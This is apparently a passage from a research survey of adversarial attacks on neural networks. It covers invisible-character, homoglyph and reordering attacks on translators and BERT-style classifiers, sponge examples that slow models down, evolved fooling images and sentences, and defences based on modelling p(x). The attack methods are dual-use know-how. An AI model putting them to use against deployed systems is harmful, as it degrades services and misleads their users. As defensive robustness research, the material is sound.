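Invisible edits solve this problem, because a reader sees the same text before and after. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used four kinds:

- characters that take up no space on the screen;
- homoglyphs, which are characters from other alphabets that look like the original letters;
- control characters that make the screen show letters in a different order from the stored text;
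- extra letters followed by backspaces.

A network processes the stored characters rather than their appearance. An invisible character inside a word can split it into two shorter words, and a character outside the network's vocabulary can become an unknown-token marker.

Their search is differential evolution, a relative of the genetic algorithm that works on lists of numbers. Each candidate is a list that specifies where to make the edits and which ones to make. To improve a candidate, the algorithm picks three others, a, b and c, and calculates

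trial = a + F · (b − c)

where F is a constant. For each number in the list, it takes either the trial value or the old one at random, with at least one trial value. The new candidate replaces the old one if its fitness is at least as high. Candidates compete only with their own replacements, and there is no fitness-proportional draw of parents like the one in the genetic algorithm for film reviews.

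Suppose the attack may insert one invisible character into "And I think about my father." and each candidate is a position in the sentence. If a = 9, b = 20, c = 12 and F = 0.5, the trial position is 9 + 0.5 × (20 − 12) = 13. Inserting the invisible character after position 13 splits "about" into "a" and "bout". Boucher and colleagues tried this edit on an English-to-French translator, and its output changed from "Et je pense à mon père" to a sentence about "un bout de course", roughly "the end of the road".

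For translation, the fitness is the Levenshtein distance between the new output and the original one, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. In the example, the distance is 33. The distance gives the attacker a graded signal from the finished text alone, whereas a classifier that returns only a label provides no such signal. A large output space therefore makes the search easier to guide in an untargeted attack.

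The distance has a bias, however. Two texts must differ by at least the difference in their lengths, so the search favours edits that make the translator run on. The results for the same sentence fit this:

| Invisible characters added | BLEU | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Correct |
| 1 | 19.3 | Mentions "un bout de course" |
| 2 | 12.4 | "father", split into "fat" and "her", becomes "ma masse adipeuse" (my body fat) |
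| 3 | 1.9 | A fluent remark about people's souls |
| 4 | 1.9 | "parent" over and over |
| 5 | 0.9 | "Et" over and over |

### Comparing tasks at five edits

Boucher and colleagues attacked models on several tasks, making up to five edits per text. All the networks in the comparison below are transformers, so the results are not direct evidence about recurrent networks. The classification figures are for whichever kind of edit worked best.

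| Task | Output | Success test | Result with five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in short texts | One of six labels | The chosen label | 79.2% |
| Textual entailment | One of three labels | The chosen label | 80.0% |
| Named entities | A label for each token | The chosen label on at least one token | 90.2% |
| Translation | A French sentence | None; BLEU measures the damage | 0.9 for the sentence above |

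The three percentages need adjusting before they can be compared. For entailment, the attackers tried all three labels as targets, including the one the network already gave, so the success rate with no edits is 33%. If the attack always succeeds on that label, an overall success rate of 80% means that it reached the other two about 70% of the time. The same correction gives 75% for emotion, which has six labels. A chosen label was not harder to reach when there were more labels, though the networks and texts also differed.

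The named-entity figure looks higher because its test is looser. Changing any one of a sentence's many tokens was enough. Boucher and colleagues define a targeted fitness for translation, the distance to a chosen sentence, but they describe only untargeted translation experiments, so they give no translation figure comparable with the 80%.

Boucher and colleagues repeated the entailment attack using only the network's label, without its scores, and success fell from 80.0% to 79.6%. This suggests that selection contributed very little, since a label-only search with these settings amounts to about 350 more or less random attempts. They do not report a random baseline, but their result fits the earlier finding for word substitution that the edits matter more than the search.

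The same search also takes longer on a translator, averaging 432 seconds to find an adversarial input, compared with 51 seconds for an entailment classifier. This may be because the translator generates its output one token at a time while the classifier runs only once, but the two networks also differ in other ways.

The same number of edits can also add different amounts of text. One edit inserts one character if it is an invisible character or a homoglyph, two if it is a deletion, and ten if it is a reordering. Reorderings changed the translations most, which may be partly because they add more text.

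The results also depend on how the text is prepared before it reaches the network, and the attack exploits a gap there as much as anything the network has learned. Invisible characters damaged translations but had no effect on the emotion and named-entity classifiers, probably because those systems discard the characters before the network receives the text. Boucher and colleagues also drew each altered text as an image and read it back with character-recognition software. This stopped every attack on the translator except some that used homoglyphs, but it lowered the BLEU score on ordinary text by 6.2%.

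The gap has not closed completely. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that look-alike characters "can effectively fool all modern LLMs", but a set of problems from one introductory course is narrow evidence for such a broad claim.

### Running time as fitness

An attacker may also want to slow a system down rather than make it produce wrong outputs. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced "sponge examples", which are inputs that make a network use as much time or energy as possible. The attacker can keep the same permitted inputs and search method, and can measure the delay without understanding the output.

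*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes how two previously proposed search methods work on images. One is a genetic algorithm that evolves a pool of random images, with or without access to the network's internals. The other uses gradients and requires full access.

Some hardware saves energy by skipping multiplications by zero. An attacker can try to cancel this saving in an image classifier with inputs that produce fewer zeros inside the network. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs* also describes simpler attacks that work about as well in a fraction of the computing time, so evolution was not essential here either.

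This kind of attack can do much more to a generator than to a classifier, because the length of a generator's output varies. An LSTM classifier that reads 30 tokens takes 30 steps, whatever the tokens are. An encoder-decoder that reads 30 tokens and writes 30 takes 60 steps. If an input keeps it writing up to a limit of 300 tokens, it takes 330 steps, which is 5.5 times as many. The attacker can also increase the number of input tokens without adding characters, by choosing characters that the system splits into many tokens. Boucher and colleagues mention that Shumailov and colleagues slowed translation by putting Chinese characters into Russian text, which may work partly because those characters are split this way.

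*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that in the original work, Shumailov and colleagues increased energy use and delay by roughly 30 times when they had access to the language networks. They also used a single input to raise a commercial translation service's response time from about one millisecond to several seconds, an increase of more than a thousand times. But one millisecond is very fast for a neural translator, so the service may have answered ordinary requests from stored results. If so, the ratio overstates how much the network slowed down.

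*Bad Characters* includes a version of this attack that a reader wouldn't notice. Boucher and colleagues ran the same differential evolution on the same English-to-French translator, with running time as the fitness. They report that the translator took at least twice as long with up to five edits per sentence, which is far less than a 30-fold slowdown. Reorderings worked best, as they did for changing the translation. Each one adds ten characters, which probably helps even more when the goal is to slow the translator.

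Running time is a poor fitness measure for most classifiers because it hardly varies with the input. Some networks, however, adjust how much they compute for each input, and *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, lists several attacks designed for them. Running time is therefore useful as a fitness measure only when the amount of computation can vary with the input, and text generation is the most common such case.

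### Attaching a classifier to an image generator

An attacker can attach a classifier to a generator and attack the classifier, which avoids the need to design a new fitness function for the generator. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) tried this on autoencoders in *Adversarial examples for generative models*. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and its decoder reconstructs the image from that vector. The networks were not recurrent, and the attacks used gradients.

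Kos and colleagues imagine two people who share an autoencoder to save bandwidth. An attacker slightly alters a picture of a kitten before the sender compresses it and transmits the latent vector, so the receiver's decoder produces a request to send money.

They compared three ways to choose the alteration. Each keeps the altered image close to the original while minimising a different loss:

- The classifier attack freezes the autoencoder, trains a small classifier on its latent vectors, and then looks for an image that this classifier assigns to the target class.
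- The output attack makes the reconstruction resemble the reconstruction of a target image.
- The latent attack makes the latent vector resemble that of a target image, or the average vector of many target images.

The attack cut the attached classifier's accuracy on handwritten digits from 98% to at most 2%, and nearly every wrong answer was the digit the attacker had chosen. The attack would have been nearly perfect if its goal had been to fool the classifier.

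The classifier attack produced reconstructions of the target digit about 22% of the time, averaged equally over all 90 pairs of original and target digits. It never did so when the target was a 4, and most of those reconstructions looked like 5s. The latent attack, aimed at average vectors, produced the target digit about 78% of the time.

Kos and colleagues conclude that the classifier is easier to fool than the generative model. That holds for this attack, but much of the difference comes from the choice of fitness function. The latent attack did far better while changing the images slightly less, by an average distance of 2.96 rather than 3.36. Kos and colleagues observe that the classifier sometimes assigns a confident label to latent vectors unlike any in the training data, and the decoder can't turn those into a plausible digit. The search only has to cross the classifier's boundary,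 so nothing steers it toward a vector that decodes well. Chen and colleagues similarly found that photographs that fooled an image classifier usually failed to control the captioner built on it.

Kos and colleagues calculated the percentages by passing each reconstruction through the encoder again and using the same attached classifier to identify the digit. The classifier is imperfect, but visual inspection supports the general pattern for the latent attack, since almost every digit they tried to turn into a zero was reconstructed as a zero.

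A search without access to the network's internals may not be able to use the latent attack, the best of these options, because it requires the latent vector, which an attacker who sees only reconstructions doesn't have. The output attack is the natural substitute. It matched the latent attack on handwritten digits and gave better results on faces, but it did much worse on photographs of house numbers, where about 5 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, compared with about 85 for the latent attack. The output attack was also roughly three times slower, because it has to decode an image at every step.

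### Why autoencoders looked harder to attack

At about the same time, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) were more pessimistic about the attacker's prospects in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*. They also attacked the latent vector, after direct attacks on the output had only blurred it. Changes as small as those that fool classifiers left the reconstructions essentially the same.

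A reconstruction can resemble its target to any degree, so they had no yes-or-no test of success. Instead, they took 25 pairs of original and target images from each of two datasets and ran the attack 100 times on each pair, with a different penalty on distortion each time. Each step closer to the target required a nearly proportional increase in distortion, until the reconstruction was about as close to the target as it could get.

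Tabacof and colleagues also found a straight line for classifiers when they plotted the log-odds of the wrong label against the level of distortion. The probability of that label jumps suddenly at some level of distortion, but the jump comes from converting scores into probabilities.

Suppose that there are two labels, and that each equal addition of distortion raises the wrong label's score by 2 relative to the correct one. The last column is for an imaginary autoencoder whose output moves steadily towards the target:

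| Distortion | Lead of the wrong label | Its probability | The autoencoder's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 25% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 98% | 100% |

Just past a distortion of 2, the classifier's label is wrong, so the attack on it has fully succeeded. At the same distortion, the attack on the autoencoder is half finished, and the output may be a blend of two digits. The success test therefore makes the classifier look fragile and the autoencoder robust, even though both networks respond to distortion at the same steady rate.

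The difference is still real, because a system that acts on a label fails at the boundary, while a person who receives a half-changed picture may notice something is wrong. But it is weak evidence that autoencoders have learned something that protects them. Tabacof and colleagues also tested ordinary autoencoders, which do not model the probability of their inputs, and found them only slightly less resistant than variational autoencoders, which do.

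The different tests of success also help to reconcile the two papers. Kos and colleagues counted a reconstruction as a success if their classifier assigned it to the target digit, even if it matched no particular image. A modest distortion can be enough to cross the classifier's boundary. Tabacof and colleagues measured the distance to one target image, which gives credit only in proportion to how close the reconstruction gets.

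### Do trends in classification predict trends in generation?

Testing classifiers takes fewer resources than testing generators, so it would help if a finding such as "larger models are more robust" held for both. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) examined how robustness changes with scale and argued that evaluations should consider future systems as well as current ones.

There is a simple reason to expect the trends to differ even when the underlying improvement is the same. Take the earlier example of a generator whose output tokens each change independently with probability 2%, and suppose that a larger model halves this to 1%. Under a test that counts any change, the results are:

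| Output length | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token (a label) | 2% | 1% |
| 20 tokens | 33% | 18% |
| 200 tokens | 98% | 87% |

The classification test shows an improvement by half, but the test on long texts shows almost none. A test that compared only the final answer, or measured the loss of quality, would show yet another trend.

*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) compares models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on ordinary text split into tokens in random, unusual ways. An invisible character has a similar effect on a word. On maths problems, all three sizes had about the same accuracy when the text was split the usual way, but the loss caused by unusual splits fell steadily, from 21% in the smallest model to 16% in the largest.

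On multiple-choice questions, the smallest model often failed to follow the instructions, so its robustness scores were arbitrary and sometimes negative. The two larger models followed them more consistently and lost little accuracy. The apparent gain in robustness on these questions was therefore a gain in following instructions. The maths results showed a steadier trend.

Maths results may not extend to larger models either. *FLUKE* (2025) made eleven kinds of edit to maths word problems and tested three sizes of Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta. The average "unrobustness" score was 10.4% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 3.8% for the 70-billion model and 5.4% for the 405-billion model. Between the smallest and largest models, the score for spelling changes fell from 10% to 2%, while the score for negation fell only from 22% to 18%.

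Both studies applied fixed or random edits and did not search for the worst ones. A model can become more robust to typical errors while an attacker still finds rare inputs that fool it. The maths problems also have a single correct answer, so a grader can treat the output much like a label even though the model writes out a solution. These results give some reason to doubt that trends in classification predict trends in generation, but they don't establish how the two compare under an adversarial search or on open-ended text.

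## Images and sentences evolved from scratch, and the argument for joint models

Most of the attacks so far start with a real review, sentence or recording and change part of it. Nguyen and colleagues instead evolved whole pictures from scratch, using two convolutional classifiers. LeNet reads handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and gets 0.94% of them wrong, while AlexNet sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. They had hoped evolution would produce pictures of recognisable objects, but most of the results were the static and abstract patterns mentioned earlier.

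### One champion per class

Nguyen and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that evolves pictures for all 1,000 categories in one run, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm would need a separate run for each. MAP-Elites keeps the best picture found so far for every category. At each step it picks one of these pictures at random, mutates it, and runs the result through the network, which returns a probability for every category. The new picture replaces the stored one in any category where the network gives it a higher probability.

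Suppose the algorithm mutates the starfish champion, and the scores for three of the classes are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Class | Current champion | New picture | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starfish | 0.30 | 0.25 | Champion stays |
| Baseball | 0.12 | 0.20 | New picture takes over |
| Lizard | 0.05 | 0.02 | Champion stays |

The mutation made the picture a worse starfish but a better baseball, so it survived as a baseball. A search for starfish alone would have thrown it away. Champions of related classes often share ancestors, and in one run the winning pictures for three kinds of lizard looked much alike. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving pictures for one class at a time gave the same results, but they don't show the data.

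### Static and patterns

They tried two ways of encoding a picture for the algorithm. The direct encoding lists every pixel, which takes 784 grey levels for a digit and 196,608 numbers for a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The search starts from random static and changes each number with a probability that starts at 10% and halves every 1,000 generations. Neighbouring pixels change independently, so the results still look like static.

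The indirect encoding is a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Its nodes compute functions such as sines and bell curves. If the brightness is sin(10y), for example, the picture has horizontal stripes, and changing the 10 to 12 moves all the stripes at once. Applying a bell curve to x makes the left half mirror the right. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already shown that CPPNs can produce recognisable pictures, which they bred by selecting the ones they liked.

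Within 50 generations, the direct encoding had produced static that LeNet labelled as each digit with at least 99.99% confidence, and by generation 200 the median confidence was 99.99% for both encodings. On ImageNet, which was harder, the direct encoding had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although it passed 99% for 45 classes. CPPNs reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations.

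For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real photographs, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. Rejecting low-confidence answers would therefore have removed more real photographs than evolved patterns.

The patterns share features with the classes AlexNet assigns them to. The starfish picture has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the baseball has red stitching on white. Evolution only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not a whole object. Many pictures also repeat one element. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some of the copies, AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, which suggests that it responds to local details more than to how an object fits together.

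Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to evolve. Nguyen and colleagues give two possible explanations and don't decide between them. ImageNet has many breeds of dogs and cats, so AlexNet was trained on more images of them, which may have made it harder to fool. A picture with dog-like features may also raise the scores of several breeds at once, so that the softmax splits the probability among them.

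### Retraining on the fooling pictures

An obvious defence is to add a class of "fooling images" to the training set. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on digits, training a new network with 6,000 evolved pictures in an eleventh class. They then evolved pictures against that network, added 1,000 of them to the training set, and trained another, repeating this until they had a series of 15 networks. Median confidence in the newly evolved pictures dipped to 73% for the fourth network and 76% for the seventh, but it rose again each time and was 99.15% for the fifteenth. By then, fooling pictures made up about a quarter of the training set.

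On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 CPPN pictures cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. When they showed the retrained network 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 of them in the fooling class. This supports their suspicion but also makes the defence look less impressive, because the network had learned to spot the style of CPPNs rather than whether a picture means anything.

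### Random noise and one gradient step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replied that evolution was "overkill", except perhaps on ImageNet. They fed a digit classifier 10,000 samples of random noise, without optimising any of them. It gave some digit a probability above 50% for 98.35% of the samples, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases.

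An attacker using noise alone cannot choose the label. The digit classifier labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5 and none as 8. To get a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues moved a noise sample one step along the gradient that raises that class's probability. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, this worked 75.3% of the time on average and 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class. Even for airplanes, an attacker therefore needs only about four samples, compared with thousands of generations of evolution.

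The comparison somewhat favors the gradient method over evolution. Goodfellow and colleagues counted a confidence of 50% as success and used only ten classes, and they warn that the success rate may fall with more. They also needed the network's weights to compute the gradient. Without the weights, an attacker who estimated the gradient one input value at a time would need about 3,000 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly 200,000 for a 256 by 256 one. The CPPN search used about 2,000 queries per class on ImageNet.

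Goodfellow and colleagues argue more persuasively that deep networks are vulnerable because they are built from mostly linear parts. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so its scores grow as the input gets larger, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Softmax regression, a linear model with no hidden layers, gave confident labels to 59.8% of the noise samples. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a learned centre, gave confident labels to none of them.

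They also trained a network to reject random noise, and its error rate on noise fell to zero. Noise samples altered by one gradient step still fooled it, much as newly evolved images fooled the retrained digit classifiers.

### The same searches on newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) reran both evolutionary attacks on AlexNet and two later classifiers, the convolutional ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They also tried a much simpler attack, SPOOF, which has no population or crossover. It starts with a black picture, sets one colour value of one random pixel to a random number, and keeps the change if the target class's probability rises.

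The table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes:

| Network | Direct encoding, 8,000 queries per class | Direct encoding, 50,000 queries | CPPN, 50,000 queries | SPOOF, 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.9% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 79.5% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 99.5% | 92.4% | 99.6% |

The first column uses the original settings, and its median for AlexNet is close to the 21.59% from 2014. With about six times as many queries, the median rose to 99.9%. The 2014 figure was therefore low because the search stopped early, not because AlexNet was resistant to static.

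SPOOF changed fewer than 4% of the pixels, so its pictures are almost entirely black. On AlexNet it took 12 minutes, compared with 74 hours for the CPPN search with the same number of queries. But it failed often, which its median confidence doesn't reflect. Its mean confidence on AlexNet was 75.4%, compared with 93.8% for the direct encoding.

Gupta and colleagues also repeated the retraining defence, but it did little. After retraining, the CPPN attack still reached 84.0% on AlexNet, down from 90.8%. SPOOF exceeded 97% on all three networks, although they allowed it three times as many queries. The one clear success was ResNet-50 against the direct encoding, where the median fell from 79.5% to 2.6%. These results are compatible with the 11.7% from 2014, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, while Nguyen and colleagues retrained all of AlexNet. They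 show that adding a class to the output of a finished network is a poor defence.

### Sentences evolved from random words

In *EFSG*, Di Giovanni and Brambilla (2020) applied the idea to text. They targeted two transformers, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, rather than recurrent networks. They fine-tuned both to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English (the CoLA dataset) and whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing (MRPC).

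The algorithm uses the same kind of selection and crossover as the genetic attack on film reviews, but it starts from a random sentence, nine words long for CoLA. It draws words with probability proportional to their frequency in the training set, and mutates a sentence by replacing one random word with another drawn the same way. Fitness is the network's probability for "yes". Each generation has 5,000 sentences, and the search runs for 125 generations on CoLA or 250 on MRPC.

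This adds up to 625,000 queries on CoLA and 1.25 million on MRPC. A sentence counts as fooling the network only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring quarter of positive training examples, a threshold of about 0.975.

The search against BERT found "round dog students loved the phrase over waffles arrived", which BERT rated acceptable with a probability of 0.986. For the second task, the algorithm keeps one sentence of the pair fixed and evolves the other. BERT gave a probability of 0.98 that "The largest gains were seen in prices, new orders, inventories and exports" means the same as "more results borrowed new wants I imported volume was seeing ordered ordered". As with the starfish, the evolved sentence contains pieces of the right answer, since "more", "new", "imported" and "ordered" echo the original.

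Di Giovanni and Brambilla then gave the sentences they had evolved against one copy of BERT to other networks. The table shows how many the other networks misclassified, at the ordinary threshold of 0.5:

| Network | Acceptability | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| BERT base, fine-tuned again | 99% | 97% |
| BERT large | 84% | 77% |
| RoBERTa base | 48% | 46% |
| BERT base, retrained on fooling sentences | 46% | 45% |

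RoBERTa looks much more robust here partly because the sentences were made for a different network. When the search was run directly against RoBERTa on the acceptability task, RoBERTa's average scores were higher than BERT's. Retraining was similarly limited, since a new search on the same task raised the retrained network's scores about as easily as the original's.

The paraphrase task was harder to attack. The search found no fooling sentences for BERT large, RoBERTa or the retrained BERT, and even against the original BERT it failed for three of six other fixed sentences. Di Giovanni and Brambilla don't know whether a longer search would have succeeded.

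The nearest equivalent for recurrent networks is the search by He and Glass, which also started from random sentences but attacked generators and used gradients. The sentences in *EFSG* would be useful for testing a check on p(x), because the algorithm puts common words in an absurd order. A check on word frequencies alone would miss them, but a recurrent language model should give them a very low probability.

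### Why a joint model might help

A discriminative classifier divides the whole space of possible inputs among its classes, including the enormous part that contains no real examples. Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, illustrate this with a classifier that tells apples from watermelons by weight. It is trained on apples of 0.2 and 0.25 kilograms and watermelons of 5.25 and 7.3 kilograms, and its boundary is at 2.75 kilograms, halfway between the heaviest apple and the lightest watermelon. Because a 50-kilogram fruit would be far beyond the boundary on the watermelon side, the classifier labels it a watermelon with high confidence, even though there may be no such fruit.

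Nguyen and colleagues thought that their pictures worked for the same reason. They suggested that one could use a joint model's p(x) to discount the model's confidence in such pictures, but they could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to pictures like ImageNet's.

Learning p(x) does not by itself lower a model's confidence, as the earlier gibberish string showed. A one-dimensional example shows how confident a joint model can remain as p(x) falls.

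### Two bell curves

Suppose that classes A and B are equally common, and each input is a single number x. In class A, x follows a bell curve (a Gaussian) centred on −1, and in class B one centred on +1, both with a variance of 1. Give the joint model these exact curves, so that it has nothing left to learn. The difference between the log-probabilities of x under the two classes is

log p(x|B) − log p(x|A) = ½(x + 1)² − ½(x − 1)² = 2x

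and Bayes' rule then gives

p(B|x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

This is exactly the function that logistic regression, the simplest discriminative classifier, would learn from unlimited data of this kind. The two models therefore have the same confidence at every x. The joint model can also compute p(x), the average of the two curves:

| x | Probability of B | p(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
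| 3 | 0.998 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

At x = 10, the joint model gives B a probability of nearly 1, even though that input is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times less likely than x = 1. Both curves are tiny at 10, but B's is e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as high as A's, and p(B|x) depends only on that ratio. The last column shows clearly that the input is unusual, but this helps only if the system checks p(x) before it acts on the label.

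Real networks can behave in much the same way. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) studied ReLU networks, whose layers apply linear functions and replace negative results with zero. If you keep scaling up an input, such a network eventually acts on it as a single linear function. The gaps between the class scores then grow in proportion to the input, like the 2x above, and the softmax turns a growing gap into a probability that approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition on the weights.

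The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, but pixel values have a fixed range. It also doesn't cover LSTMs on text, because their gates are not piecewise linear and their word embeddings come from a finite list. It explains why a network's confidence need not drop as inputs move away from the data, but it doesn't prove that any particular picture or sentence will fool a network.

### Building the discount into the answer

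Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, turned the discount into a formula. They added a second density, q(x), for inputs that have nothing to do with the task, and assumed that for those inputs every label is equally likely. With two classes, and equal chances of a relevant and an irrelevant input, the new confidence is

[p(B|x) · p(x) + ½ · q(x)] / [p(x) + q(x)]

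This probability is close to the ordinary p(B|x) when p(x) is much larger than q(x), and close to one half when p(x) is much smaller. For the example above, let q(x) be a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The probability of B then falls only from 0.88 to 0.82 at x = 1, but from 0.998 to 0.71 at x = 3. At x = 10, it is 0.5 to more than ten decimal places.

The formula changes the confidence but never the ranking of the labels. At x = 10 the system still assigns slightly higher confidence to B, so the formula doesn't protect a user who sees only the label. An attacker who sees only the label also can't tell that the confidence has dropped.

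Meinke and Hein proved that the confidence approaches 1/M far from the training data, where M is the number of classes, provided that q(x) is wider than p(x). If q(x) were narrower, it would vanish faster than p(x) and the overconfidence would return. They could also guarantee low confidence throughout a region around a noise picture. In regions where their classifier's confidence could not exceed 1.1/M, or 11% with ten classes, they used gradients to search for pictures that other detection methods would accept. Each of the other methods failed on at least one dataset.

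They modelled both densities as sums of bell curves, which describe pictures rather poorly. They chose these because nobody can easily control what more powerful generative models do far from the data, and those models sometimes give high likelihoods to pictures unlike any they were trained on. Hein and colleagues had earlier avoided generative models for this reason and trained their classifier to be unsure about noise instead. The 2014 suggestion relies on a low p(x) to produce low confidence, so it has a serious problem if the model gives unfamiliar pictures a high p(x).

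An attacker who knows about the check can also search for an input that raises p(x) and p(B|x) together. Their product is p(x,B), which in the bell-curve example is highest at x = 1, the centre of class B. With a perfect joint model, the search would therefore produce a typical member of class B rather than a fooling input, but if the model is imperfect, the search may find the inputs for which p(x) is too high. How hard a joint model is to fool thus depends on how accurate p(x) is where the model had no training data.

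Kardan and Stanley showed that a classifier can become more cautious without any explicit p(x). They gave each class several output units, which share a softmax and so compete, and multiplied the units' outputs to get the class's score. With two units per class, training pushes both towards 0.5 on examples of that class, so their product, scaled up by four, approaches 1. Far from the training data, the units need not agree, and if they output 0.9 and 0.1, the score is only 0.36. A gradient-based attack produced fooling pictures with over 99% confidence in all 200 attempts on an ordinary digit classifier, but in only 47% of attempts on this one. This is a real improvement, though only on digits, and it leaves the problem unsolved.

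### Inputs that stay close to real ones

Even an accurate p(x) may not help against perturbed inputs, because they lie near real data. Goodfellow and colleagues explain how small changes to an input can have a large effect on a linear classifier. If the input has n numbers, the weights have an average magnitude of m, and the attacker moves every number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn, which can be large when n is large even if ε is tiny.

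The same calculation works for p(x). Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Across real inputs, the score then has a standard deviation of 1. Moving every number by 0.05 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 0.05 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 5, or five standard deviations, which can take the probability of a label from 12% to 95%. The same change lowers log p(x) by 12.5 on average. This is less than a fifth of its standard deviation among real inputs, which is about 71, so the altered input still looks ordinary.

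An input far from the data is much easier to detect. For example, doubling all 10,000 numbers lowers log p(x) by about 15,000, or more than 200 standard deviations.

However, the most probable single input in this example is a blank picture, in which every number is 0. Its log p(x) is about 5,000 higher than that of a typical real input, although a real input would almost never look like it. A filter that rejects only low values of p(x) would accept it, and perhaps also nearly blank pictures like SPOOF's. To catch them, the filter would also have to reject values that are too high. Something similar may happen with text, since He and Glass found that an input with "i" five times in a row could pass their likelihood check.

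Pixels in real pictures depend on each other so strongly that a good model of p(x) might detect changes that would be lost in the example, though perturbed inputs may still escape a check on p(x). But training a network to model its inputs does not automatically make it robust. Goodfellow and colleagues report that a generatively trained network misclassified 97.5% of perturbed digits.

For text, how easily a perplexity filter can detect an attack depends heavily on how many words the attacker changes. Suppose that a 100-word review has a perplexity of 100, and that each synonym swap lowers its log-probability by 3, which makes the text about 20 times less likely. One swap raises the perplexity only to 103. Fifteen swaps, about as many as were used in the first genetic attack on film reviews, raise it to 157, which a filter might detect if genuine reviews don't vary that much.

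## Generative and discriminative classifiers under the same attacks

The simplest test of the 2014 suggestion is to attack a generative model and a discriminative one in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on handwritten digits, in the paper where they called evolution overkill. Their generative model was a deep Boltzmann machine, which models the pixels and the label together. It mislabelled only 0.88% of ordinary MNIST digits and needed no discriminative classifier on top, so attacking its labels meant attacking the generative model itself.

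The generative model's 97.5% error rate on perturbed digits, mentioned earlier, came from one step of the fast gradient sign method, with ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The same attack raised a discriminative network's error rate to 89.4%. The attacker had exact gradients in both cases, so hidden gradients can't have distorted the comparison. But Goodfellow and colleagues looked only at the predicted labels, so their result doesn't show whether a check on p(x) would have caught the altered digits.

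### One generator for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, got much better results with a generative classifier made of ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. A variational autoencoder treats its latent vector z as random. The vector follows a bell curve, and the decoder G turns it into a picture, with some noise on each pixel. The probability of a picture x is then an integral over every possible z, which is too hard to compute exactly. Training maximises a lower bound instead:

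log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the encoder's estimate of which latent vectors could have produced x. The first term rewards accurate reconstructions. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and it penalises the encoder when q(z|x) differs from the bell curve.

The encoder is an ordinary network that an attacker could fool, so Schott and colleagues dropped it after training. To score a digit class, they try 8,000 random latent vectors, improve the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, and compute the bound there. Apart from a constant and the penalty on z, the score for class y is

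−‖G_y(z) − x‖² / (2σ²)

so the winning label is the digit whose decoder can redraw the input most closely.

This limits how fast a score can change. If an attacker moves x by a distance ε, the distance from x to any other picture changes by at most ε. Suppose the closest 7 the decoders can produce is at distance 3 from x, and the closest 1 is at distance 5. Ignoring the penalty on z, no change smaller than (5 − 3)/2 = 1 can turn the label from 7 to 1. Schott and colleagues used such a bound to guarantee an average safe distance of 0.69, compared with 0.48 for an earlier guarantee on a discriminative network. The guarantee assumes that the search over z finds the best reconstruction.

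They also built a discount into the confidence, much like the one Meinke and Hein later proposed. If ℓ_y is the score for class y, then

p(y|x) = (e^{αℓ_y} + η) / Σ_c (e^{αℓ_c} + η)

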